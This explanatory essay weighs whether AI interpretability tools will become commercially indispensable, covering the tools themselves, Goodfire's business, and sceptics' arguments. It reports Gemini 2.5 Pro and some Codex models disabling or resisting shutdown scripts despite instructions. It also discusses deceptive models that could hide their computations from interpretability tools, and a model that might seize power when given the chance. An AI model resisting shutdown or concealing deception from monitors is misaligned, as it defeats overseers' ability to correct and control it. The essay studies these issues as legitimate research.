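# Could interpretability tools become commercially indispensable for debugging and compliance?

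## What the tools are and what "indispensable" would mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. It is needed because engineers create modern AI systems by writing a training procedure and running it over a great deal of data, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. Training produces a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns inputs into outputs. The network may work well without its makers knowing why it turned down one loan applicant or gave one customer a wrong answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap".

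An interpretability tool is a method for explaining a model's behaviour from its internal state or from the influence of its inputs. Scientific curiosity and safety concerns have driven much of the research, but businesses have their own reasons to want such tools. Whether businesses will come to rely on them depends on the tool, the job and the alternatives.

### White-box and black-box methods

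Which tools a firm can use depends on how much of the model it can see. Black-box methods work from a model's inputs and outputs, along with any reasoning the model writes out before its answer. White-box methods need the model's internals, meaning its weights and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also describe degrees of grey-box access, where a developer lets an outsider see some of the internals, and "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

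Whether a business has black-box or white-box access to a model often depends on whether it rents the model or holds a copy. A firm that uses a model through a vendor's interface sees little beyond the text it sends and receives, but it can inspect the whole model if it runs an open-weight one, meaning one whose developer has published the weights.

Researchers differ on how much an outsider can learn without access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing misses unusual failures, because nobody can try every input, and that it doesn't let testers study a model separately from the filters around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. Such tests show how the whole system behaves in practice, work on any model, and don't require the auditor to be an expert in its design.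 The two positions are compatible, because the minimum access may not be enough, but only Casper and colleagues' argument gives a reason to pay for white-box tools.

### The tools

Most white-box tools work from a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, likens them to neural activity in a brain in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers with a list of 4,096 numbers at each (Qwen Team, *Qwen-Scope*, 2026), so one token produces about 147,000 numbers. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with each input, so they can help explain why the model gave a particular answer. Nobody can read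 them in raw form, because a single position in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for one output. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications on income, existing debts and years at the current address. An attribution method might show that one applicant's debts lowered the score a lot and their income raised it slightly. Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, need only black-box access, because they work by varying the inputs and recording how the score changes. Others, such as the saliency maps that highlight the influential parts of an image, rely on calculations inside the network. A firm would use any of these methods to learn which inputs mattered to a particular decision. They don't show how the model used those inputs, as Barez and colleagues point out. Different methods can also give substantially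 different answers about the same prediction.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To make one, researchers collect examples with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activations on both, and train the classifier to tell them apart. A probe needs white-box access, but only to the activations. It can detect only a property that someone has thought to look for, and a positive result shows that the activations contain information about the property, not that the model used that information to produce its answer.

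A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Nobody has to name the property of interest in advance. The dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 64,000 features, and at most 50 or 100 of them, depending on the version, can be active at once. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers gather the passages that activate it most strongly and have another language model describe what they share. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the tool to a microscope. An engineer would use it to see which recognisable concepts were active when an answer went wrong. Using the autoencoder requires access to the model's activations, and training it requires a very large number of them.

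The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. In feature attribution, it means an input variable, such as income. In work on sparse autoencoders, it means a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the Chinese language. A lender knows its input variables before it builds the model, but researchers have to discover the directions afterwards.

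Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Engineers add a feature's direction to the activations to strengthen the concept it represents, or subtract it to weaken the concept. This requires deeper access than probing because engineers must be able to change the activations as well as read them. It lets them test whether a feature affects the behaviour, and sometimes fix the problem.

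Circuit tracing aims to recover the steps a model takes between an input and an output. It produces a graph whose nodes are features or parts of the network and whose links show how one influences the next. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a feature for Texas feeding into the answer "Austin". Circuit tracing needs full access to the model's internals. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* introduces a free library for popular open-weight models, but says the graphs reveal the steps only partially. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain one token at a time, which makes it harder to trace faults that develop over a long answer.

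Everything so far applies to a model that already exists, but engineers can instead build a model that people can read from the start. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) places decision trees and linear models in this tradition, along with newer designs such as concept bottleneck models, which route their computation through concepts that the designers picked. A medical model might first score a list of symptoms and then derive the diagnosis from those scores alone. Anyone who has the model can then see the grounds for a decision without a separate tool. Accuracy can suffer if the chosen concepts leave out something that matters. Only the party that trains the model has this option, so a firm cannot add it to a model it has bought.

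### One fault, two investigations

A shop runs a support chatbot for English-speaking customers. Every so often, an answer breaks into Chinese.

A black-box investigation starts with the transcripts. Engineers look for what the bad conversations share, rerun the same prompts many times to see how often the fault returns, and then change one thing at a time: the standing instructions, the help pages that the chatbot draws on, the model version, the server. If the model writes out its reasoning, they read that too. They might then reword the instructions, or add a language check that discards a bad answer and requests another. They might also find that the fault lies outside the model. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of degraded and inconsistent answers, and Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure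 Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One misrouted requests and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. Another was a server misconfiguration that corrupted the output, and the third was a compiler bug. Engineers studying the activations of a correctly served copy of the model would have found nothing wrong with it.

A white-box investigation starts from a single bad answer. The Qwen Team investigated one from their own model, which had mixed Chinese text into its reply to an English prompt. They ranked the sparse autoencoder's features by how active they were, and a Chinese-language feature stood out. When they suppressed it and ran the model again, the reply came out in English. Their further tests on five models make the link between the feature and the language switch more convincing. The feature's strength rose over the tokens just before the switch, and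 subtracting the feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference.

The team call this an interpretable explanation of the failure, but it explains rather little. Saying that a Chinese-language feature is active just before Chinese text appears comes close to restating the symptom, and it leaves open why this prompt activated the feature. The engineers did gain something specific to turn down, which transcripts alone do not give them. Suppressing the feature in a live product, however, means intervening at every token, and the team warn that such interventions may harm performance on unrelated tasks.

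Which investigation the shop can run depends on its access to the model. If it rents the chatbot's model through an interface, it can only do the black-box work and then file a complaint with the vendor. If it runs an open-weight model, it can also examine the model's internals.

### Four payoffs

Casper and colleagues list debugging, explaining automated decisions and providing evidence for liability claims among the uses of deeper access to a model. Reassuring customers is another commercial motive. In several of these cases, the person who uses the tool does not pay for it.

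Debugging is the simplest use. The users are engineers, and the company that holds the model pays for the tools from its engineering budget. Zhang and colleagues complain that the opacity of language models severely limits anyone's ability to debug them efficiently, so the tools would save money by shortening outages and reducing trial and error. An explanation is good enough if it leads to a lasting fix, even if it wouldn't convince anyone outside the company.

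In a regulatory audit, compliance staff, the outside auditor and the public supervisor use the tools, and the regulated company normally pays for them. These users are sceptical, and faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output, matters much more to them than to an engineer with a deadline, because a plausible but wrong explanation could hide unlawful discrimination. Banks are obvious potential buyers, and some of their staff already work on the problem. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net, two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with white-box tools.

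In liability defence, lawyers and expert witnesses use the tools, usually after someone has been harmed, and the company facing the claim or its insurer pays. The company wants a record showing that the system worked as it should or that the fault lay elsewhere, but the same record can help the claimant. Casper and colleagues note that European liability rules may oblige companies to disclose evidence to claimants. A company that expects its explanations to look bad in court therefore has a reason not to generate them.

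Customer assurance takes place before a sale. The seller pays to produce evidence for the buyer's risk or procurement team and hopes to earn the money back in contracts. The evidence buyers want may have little to do with the inside of a model. Chain of Thought's *What does it actually take to ship AI in a regulated industry?* (2026), a write-up of an interview with Andreas Cleve, chief executive of the AI company Corti, calls for provenance for every component: the data that goes in, the model card (a short document on a model's purpose and limits), the place of hosting, the encryption, and the reason for each change. A seller can supply all of this without examining the model's activations.

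### A scale of indispensability

Enthusiasts and sceptics often misunderstand each other because a tool can be useful without being close to indispensable. The difference depends on how the tool compares with a baseline, the cheapest method that does the same job. Barez and colleagues make this comparison when they ask whether safety tasks can be done just as well without interpretability. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained that he has similarly moved his team towards work they can check against testable tasks. For a commercial tool, the steps are as follows.

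| Step | What an observer would have to see |
|---|---|
| Useful | A documented case in which somebody used the tool on a real problem and acted correctly on the result |
| Competitive with the baseline | A test on the same task in which the tool matches or beats the cheapest alternative on accuracy, time or cost |
| Standard practice | Most firms in a line of business use the tool routinely and pay for it themselves |
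| Indispensable | A firm that dropped the tool would suffer serious loss, and no cheaper substitute would prevent it |

Repairing one wrong-language reply puts the sparse autoencoder on the first step. The Qwen Team also used its language features to guide retraining, so that the finished model would need no intervention while it ran. With ordinary retraining on the larger of two datasets, 0.96% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers contained unwanted Chinese. Two rival methods that did not use the sparse autoencoder each reduced this to 0.70%, and the guided method reduced it to 0.66%. For unwanted Korean, the rate was 0.43% with ordinary retraining, 0.22% and 0.23% with the rivals, and 0.07% with the guided method. The tool is therefore competitive on this task, though its lead is much smaller for Chinese than for Korean. A firm would also want to know what the sparse autoencoder cost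 to train, which these error rates don't show.

However, Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools that read activations gave AI agents no advantage over the plain transcript in predicting how a model would behave under changed conditions. Debugging methods that don't use interpretability are also improving. After a bug in Anthropic's coding product, the company tested whether its own models could have caught it from the source code. InfoQ (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the code, and Opus 4.6 did not. That improvement took one model generation, so an interpretability tool that outperforms these methods this year may not do so next year.

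A tool can also reach the top of the scale without outperforming the alternatives, because a law, a supervisor or a large customer requires it. The four payoffs therefore need separate verdicts. Engineers will drop a debugging tool as soon as something cheaper works as well, while a compliance department will keep a mediocre tool for as long as the rules require it. But a firm can have a duty to explain its decisions without having to use a particular tool. If the supervisor accepts explanations from a black-box method, the firm doesn't need a white-box one.

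## The case that business will come to depend on them

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent believer in commercial demand for interpretability, and his company has funded the research since its founding. He set out his view in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The essay is mostly about safety and makes the business argument in only a few passages, but others in the industry have since built companies on a similar one.

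### Amodei's argument

Amodei starts from the opacity of AI models, which are, in his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase, "grown more than they are built". Because the models are opaque, firms can't set firm limits on what they will do, so they keep them out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical jobs, where a few mistakes could be very harmful. Amodei thinks better interpretability would let firms limit the range of possible errors, which would open up work that is now closed to AI.

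Amodei calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" for uses where the law requires explainable decisions, such as mortgage assessment. This argument depends on what the law requires of lenders, which he asserts but doesn't examine.

So a company that can explain its models could sell where its rivals cannot. He writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries where explanations are especially valued, and that competitors who don't want this should invest more in the field themselves. He wants them to do that anyway for safety reasons, so he is partly trying to spur them on.

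This was a forecast about tools Anthropic did not yet have. The company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and suspected that even a small model contains at least a billion concepts. Amodei conceded that a gap remained between theory and practical value. As evidence of practical use, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams hunted for it. Several teams found the fault, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those teams needed the tools to succeed.

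Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching a more ambitious goal, a general scan of a model comparable to a medical MRI, in five to ten years. He thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans because nobody could yet say what a law should require of companies. He preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability to test models before release. His case rests on competition and existing explanation duties rather than a new mandate.

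Earlier in 2025 he had described the same research differently. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, he said that interpretability had "no commercial value" for the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and that such value was only starting to appear in the distance. The two statements are consistent, since one is about the past and the other about the future, but he used them for different purposes. The interviewer had asked how Anthropic would answer a cynic who called its mission marketing, and Amodei's first example of sincerity was a research team that earned nothing. In the essay, he uses the prospect of earnings to push competitors into the field. He did not mention on either occasion a contract that Anthropic won because it could explain its model.

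Amodei's premise that opacity keeps models out of important work has held up rather poorly. Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that sells interpretability tools, wrote in its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that AI models were already writing large amounts of production code and had entered military use while their decision-making remained opaque. Goodfire meant this as a warning, but it is also evidence that many organisations will deploy a model they don't understand if it works well enough. The premise still holds, but only where somebody must give reasons for a decision or where a single error is ruinous.

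### Debugging a model as one debugs software

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that neural networks are moving into more and more mission-critical settings, and that people will need to understand, edit and debug them. On his account, demand for interpretability tools comes from models that are already in use and going wrong.

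Goodfire's complaint about current AI development is that "we take a bunch of data and throw it at the model". Developers then watch metrics and loss curves, which chart the model's error during training. If the model learns an unwanted behavior, they adjust the data or the reward, train again and see what happens. A programmer, by contrast, can step through the code, find the line causing a bug and change only that line. Goodfire says it wants AI to be "understood, debugged, and shaped like software".

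An example from Goodfire's research shows the appeal of interpretability tools for debugging. If someone who has had four drinks asks whether to drive home because everyone else has had eight, models consistently say yes. According to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, a researcher traced the answer to a single neuron, one of the network's basic units. Its activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Increasing its activity corrected the answer without side effects. Developers working only from transcripts would probably have written new training examples about drink-driving and hoped that the lesson carried over.

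Goodfire also wants to catch faults before they get into a model. In what it calls predictive data debugging, researchers run planned training examples through a model whose features they have already identified. They look for active concepts that the developers didn't intend to affect, and trace each one to the examples responsible. Finding a bad example before training saves a developer the cost of a failed run. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and their training data, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used its materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and to test targeted fixes.

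The repairs are less impressive than the diagnosis. Goodfire's researchers compared removing the offending data with changing the reward, and found that both had roughly the same effect and did roughly the same damage elsewhere. Balsam compares a model to an old codebase full of modules that interact when they shouldn't, and says the field has become good at reading it but hasn't yet learned to restructure it. He calls steering "cheating" because it proves that a mechanism matters without offering a general solution. The analogy with software therefore covers about half of a programmer's job. A diagnosis still has commercial value if it tells engineers which data to change, though they have to make the repair by changing that data.

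### What is on sale

Goodfire advertises its main product, Silico, in *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico is an AI agent with a workspace around it, and Balsam sums it up as "AIs that can debug other AIs". Given a research question, it plans experiments, runs them across a cluster of processors and returns results that the user can inspect down to the code. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, its tools include probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution, which traces behaviour back to training data. Goodfire built Silico for its own staff and decided to sell it after seeing how much it sped up their research.

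Goodfire charges $1,000 a month for a subscription, priced per seat for enterprise customers. The subscription includes enough credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and customers can also spend the credits on processor time. Those who bring their own processors pay nothing extra for computing. Goodfire also sells research projects that its staff carry out with the client, and these "can easily reach 7 figures", according to the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz.

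The intended buyers of interpretability tools are organisations that train or fine-tune models, which excludes the many businesses that rent a model through an interface. If those businesses come to depend on the tools, they will mostly do so indirectly, through a vendor that uses them.

It is also hard to tell how much of Silico's value comes from interpretability. Balsam named four things it offers that a general coding agent does not: infrastructure for training and studying very large models, research judgement that Goodfire's scientists have written into its instructions, an interface that makes results easy to check, and an ability to stay on course over long projects. A researcher who never looked at a model's activations could want most of these. Two early users fit this description. Baseten is using Silico to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and Prime Intellect is using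 it to automate the later stages of training. Strong sales of Silico would show demand for automated research, only some of which would be demand for looking inside models.

Goodfire's second line of business is scientific discovery. Prima Mente, a healthcare startup, has a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, a clue missing from the scientific literature, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). A drug company might pay well for findings like that. They have little to do with debugging or compliance, so Goodfire could prosper even if its tools never became necessary for either.

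### Investment, customers and revenue

Investment is the easiest possible sign of demand to find. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, the last at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its backers include Menlo Ventures, B Capital, Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Anthropic joined the 2025 round the month Amodei published his essay. These sums show that experienced investors expect a market, but the investors were also betting on the scientific work and on a team that a large AI company might want to buy.

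OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for the interpretability startup Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during that period. This episode comes closer than any other to what believers predict, because a developer with ample engineers and full access to its own models still sought outside help in explaining a failure.

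Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but the two companies are now working together. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from within. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, the arrangement is better evidence of commercial demand than an independent assessment would be, because OpenAI would be bringing in the tools to improve its own product. But the arrangement is still a pilot, and OpenAI presents it as part of its safety commitments.

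Named customers exist too, but the word "customer" covers a range of relationships.

| Organisation | What the work is about | Relationship with Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Prima Mente | Finding out what an Alzheimer's detection model relies on | One of its first customers |
| Mayo Clinic | Studying models trained on DNA | Collaborator |
| Radical AI | Materials science | Partner |
| Rakuten | Detecting personal data with probes | Deployment in a live product |
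| Baseten | Making models cheaper to run | User of Silico |
| Prime Intellect | Automating the later stages of training | User of Silico |
| OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Embedded assessor |

A collaborator may pay nothing, and a user may have a discount or a grant, both of which Goodfire offered when it launched Silico. Of the seven projects, OpenAI's is debugging in the sense Amodei and Ho mean, Rakuten's is monitoring, and three others are scientific. None involves explaining a decision to a borrower, a court or a regulator, which is where Amodei expected explanations to command a premium.

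Repeat revenue would be the most persuasive sign, because a firm that renews a contract has tried the tool and found it worth the money. Goodfire's February announcement gives a valuation and a list of partners, but no sales figure, number of paying clients or renewal rate. Balsam said of the Silico subscription that "we're not currently making significant money at this price". Low margins are common in a new product, and the seven-figure projects suggest that some companies value the expertise highly. But a client may pay for one large project, learn what it wanted and leave. The public record supports the first step on the scale from useful to indispensable and gives some reason to expect the second, but it contains no evidence yet about the last two.

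### The precedent of human feedback

Believers can point to training from human feedback, a safety technique that became a commercial necessity. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Amodei, developed the method in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT five years later, and few developers would now release a chatbot without some version of it.

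Training on human feedback was widely adopted mainly because customers could see the difference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A technique that improves answers more than a hundredfold increase in size is easy to sell, and competitors had to match it. Interpretability has produced no improvement that large.

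Goodfire's best candidate is its work on hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. In *Understand and debug your AI model*, the company says it cut hallucinations by 58% in one language model by using interpretability to guide training, at about a ninetieth of the cost per intervention of using another language model as a judge. As with human feedback, users would notice an improvement of that size, and the developer could charge for a better product. Neither is true of an audit, which explains the product without changing it. The precedent of human feedback therefore favours tools that help train models over tools that only explain them, and Goodfire has begun to put more of its effort into training.

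Human feedback was also easy to carry from one model to the next. Raters don't need to know anything about the network, so a developer could repeat the procedure on each new release. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is trained on a particular model's activations, so a new model needs a new one. Scale used to be another objection, but it has weakened. Goodfire says it has repeated its data-debugging work on models as large as Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The remaining objection is the cost of redoing the work for every release.

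The precedent is less encouraging for anyone selling a particular tool, because developers can replace a method while still needing what it does. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, as an alternative to relying on human feedback. Developers still needed to train models to behave as people want, but they could replace much of the human rating that first made this training work. Similarly, they may find that they can't release a model without some way of tracing its faults, but they could choose a method that doesn't examine the model's internals.

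## The case that they will stay optional, or do little for safety

Critics of interpretability make two claims that are easy to confuse. Some say firms will never depend on interpretability tools because they can get the same results more cheaply without looking inside a model. Others say the tools won't catch the failures that safety researchers fear most, however many firms buy them. Neither claim implies the other. A bank might need the tools to satisfy its regulator even if they couldn't detect a deceptive model, and a tool that could detect one might still find no buyers.

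### Cheaper ways to do the same job

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a fault that seemed well suited to white-box tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer terminal. It had been told that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The company's interpretability team wanted to know whether the model was resisting human control or had a more innocent reason.

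Examining the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, so the team began by reading its written reasoning. The model appeared confused. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes chose to finish the problems. The team then added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, and investigated no further after the model complied every time.

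These researchers had full access to the model and years of practice with model internals, and they still found the answer by reading and rewording text. A firm with neither advantage has even less reason to start with white-box tools. But this was an easy case, because the model had written down the conflict that caused the fault. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, and nobody outside OpenAI could look for the reason.

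Interpretability tools also compete with retraining. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team call "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline for changing what a model learns. Methods that use activations during training have to beat it by a wide margin, because developers would need to alter their existing training systems to use them. Every extra component also adds a setting to tune and more places for bugs. In the team's experience, people don't use tools that are too complicated.

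Chris Potts of Stanford University describes a more general version of this view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Sceptics argue that engineering is about results, and that at this stage it is more efficient to improve models by messy trial and error than to stop and work out a theory. Potts calls this a "wait and see" position, and replies that anyone who holds it should hope that somebody else is making the opposite bet. Most firms can accept that, because they can let Anthropic and Google pay for the research and then adopt whatever works. They might still become customers for interpretability tools, but later.

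A critic who says the tools will stay optional has to show that cheap methods are enough for every job a firm must do, but the examples show only that they are enough for many. If engineers always try the cheap methods first, white-box tools will be used on the faults that remain, which will be few but probably also the hardest and most expensive. The commercial objection is therefore a good reason to expect a small market, but a much weaker reason to think the tools won't be necessary.

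### What buyers can see through an interface

Most businesses rent their models through a vendor's interface, which returns text and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but no activations. Even Google DeepMind's researchers could only speculate about the Codex models, because OpenAI keeps the weights private. They guessed that models trained heavily on code tend to treat a shutdown script as a puzzle to solve.

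Vendors have reasons to keep withholding their models' activations. Sharing them might help a competitor copy the model, and it would mean sending a lot of data. A 1,000-token answer from even a small model such as Qwen3-8B would come with about 147 million activation values, which few customers would know how to use.

A vendor could instead run the tools itself and send the customer only the result, such as a warning from a probe. That would solve the technical problem, but the customer would have to trust the vendor's report, which an auditor or a court may not want to do.

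So the access problem mostly determines who will operate the tools and pay for them directly, but it doesn't show that nobody needs them. It hurts independent sellers more than the research itself, since the largest developers employ their own interpretability teams. OpenAI's approach to Goodfire also shows how quickly a large customer can try to buy its supplier.

Limited access can hurt black-box methods too. Some vendors show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Those customers can't read the reasoning itself the way Google DeepMind's team did, so they have to vary the prompt and see what changes.

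### Decisions that a simple model could make

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to relying on explanations of opaque models when the stakes are high. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that an after-the-fact explanation can never match the model perfectly. If it did, nobody would need the original model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it can't tell which.

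Rudin also argued that firms don't have to accept opaque models to get accurate ones, at least where the data consist of well-defined variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. She and her colleagues built a model with three short rules about age, sex and the number of previous offences, and it predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

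A lender that uses a simple points-based scorecard can read the reasons for a refusal directly from it, without white-box tools or feature attribution. This complicates Amodei's example of a legal barrier, which was mortgage assessment.

The argument does not extend to language models, because nobody has a model with only a few rules that can do their work, such as answering a customer's letter. Google DeepMind's team report some progress on building large models that people can read from the start, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable ones. Rudin's proposal could therefore reduce demand for explanations in lending and similar fields, but not for chatbots and coding agents. Even lenders may not follow the advice, because an opaque model that predicts defaults slightly better than a scorecard may earn them enough extra money to pay for the explanations.

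### Large models and short explanations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) make an argument about the largest models that resembles Rudin's. They object to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its individual neurons and circuits. They point out that scientists who study complex systems usually begin with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

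The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a kilobyte captured the model's behaviour, engineers could replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation has to leave things out. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, it omits the many unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases.

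This is a sound objection to explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but firms rarely need that. An engineer who wants to know why one reply came out in Chinese can get a short answer that is true and useful, just as a forecaster can say which storm delayed a flight without following every molecule. The objection is more serious for an auditor or safety researcher who wants assurance about every input, including unusual ones.

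Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, in which exciting methods have repeatedly disappointed. A 2020 paper found that saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried a second dataset. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and a small change in the task's format weakened the result. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent". This record is a good reason to doubt new claims, although it can't show that a particular newer tool fails.

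Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. It involves reading and changing a model's activations, as probes and steering do. Their objection is therefore to one style of explanation, and a firm that agreed with the essay could still buy white-box tools. They also argue that Amodei's comparison with a medical MRI supports their view, because a brain scan shows which regions are active but doesn't trace anyone's thoughts neuron by neuron.

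### Segerie and Casper in 2023

The objection that interpretability does little for safety is older. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) examined Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways the research might reduce AI risk and rejected most of them. Segerie taught AI safety and regretted steering too many students towards interpretability. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about it.

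His general complaint was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, its researchers would most likely have used ordinary prompting. The Gemini shutdown case went much as he expected two years later, although the finding was confusion rather than deception.

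Segerie criticised the hope that auditors could list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun, as a weapons filter must. He argued that the dangerous properties are broad abilities, such as hacking or awareness of one's own situation, which depend on many harmless parts. A model's awareness of its situation would include knowing the date, its location and what its users need. Removing those parts would make the model safer, but nobody would want to use it.

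Segerie also borrowed an argument from Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had the chance to seize power may contain no plan to do so, but might still take the chance if one came along. Auditors could read such a model perfectly and find nothing. This is a real difficulty, but it counts equally against relying on any kind of inspection, including reading a model's written reasoning, which Segerie preferred.

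*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* calls Segerie's post largely good and well argued, but disagrees with it. Blanket claims are easier to refute than narrow ones, since one good counterexample is enough. Segerie later conceded that the field had made more progress than he expected, but said he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task.

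In his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, also from 2023, Stephen Casper examined what a practising engineer would gain from the tools and, according to Segerie's summary, concluded that it was very little. Nobody had publicly reported using an interpretability technique in production with a leading model such as ChatGPT. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, used a crude filter for unacceptable pictures. It turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how close that was to the embeddings of forbidden concepts. They would presumably have used something better if interpretability research had offered it. Casper also criticised researchers for choosing flattering examples, working on toy models and relying on human labour that could not keep up with larger models.

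The filter is a slightly odd example, because a neural network computes the embedding, and comparing it with a concept is close to using a probe. The point about production is also out of date, now that Rakuten runs probes in a live product. Casper's standard, that interpretability should be judged by the same criteria as any other solution to the same problem, has held up better.

Casper later led the 2024 paper that argued for giving auditors access to model internals. The two positions are consistent, since auditors may need that access even if few of today's tools make good use of it.

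### Nanda on deceptive AI

Nanda did much to popularise mechanistic interpretability, so people noticed when he changed his mind. He had once accepted the argument that testers will have to look inside a capable, deceptive model to learn the truth, because it can say whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) disputes that argument.

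Nanda thinks this argument judges the flaws of black-box methods more harshly than those of white-box methods. Current interpretability tools miss things and mislabel some of what they find, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy special cases, and nobody can be sure which part would contain deception. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that known tools miss them. A search that finds no deception is weak evidence that there is none, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough or whether it would take 99.99%.

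One reader suggested that researchers could get around this last problem if they understood 99.9% of a model, by running only that part and discarding the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover about 20% to 50% of the tiny fragments they are meant to explain.

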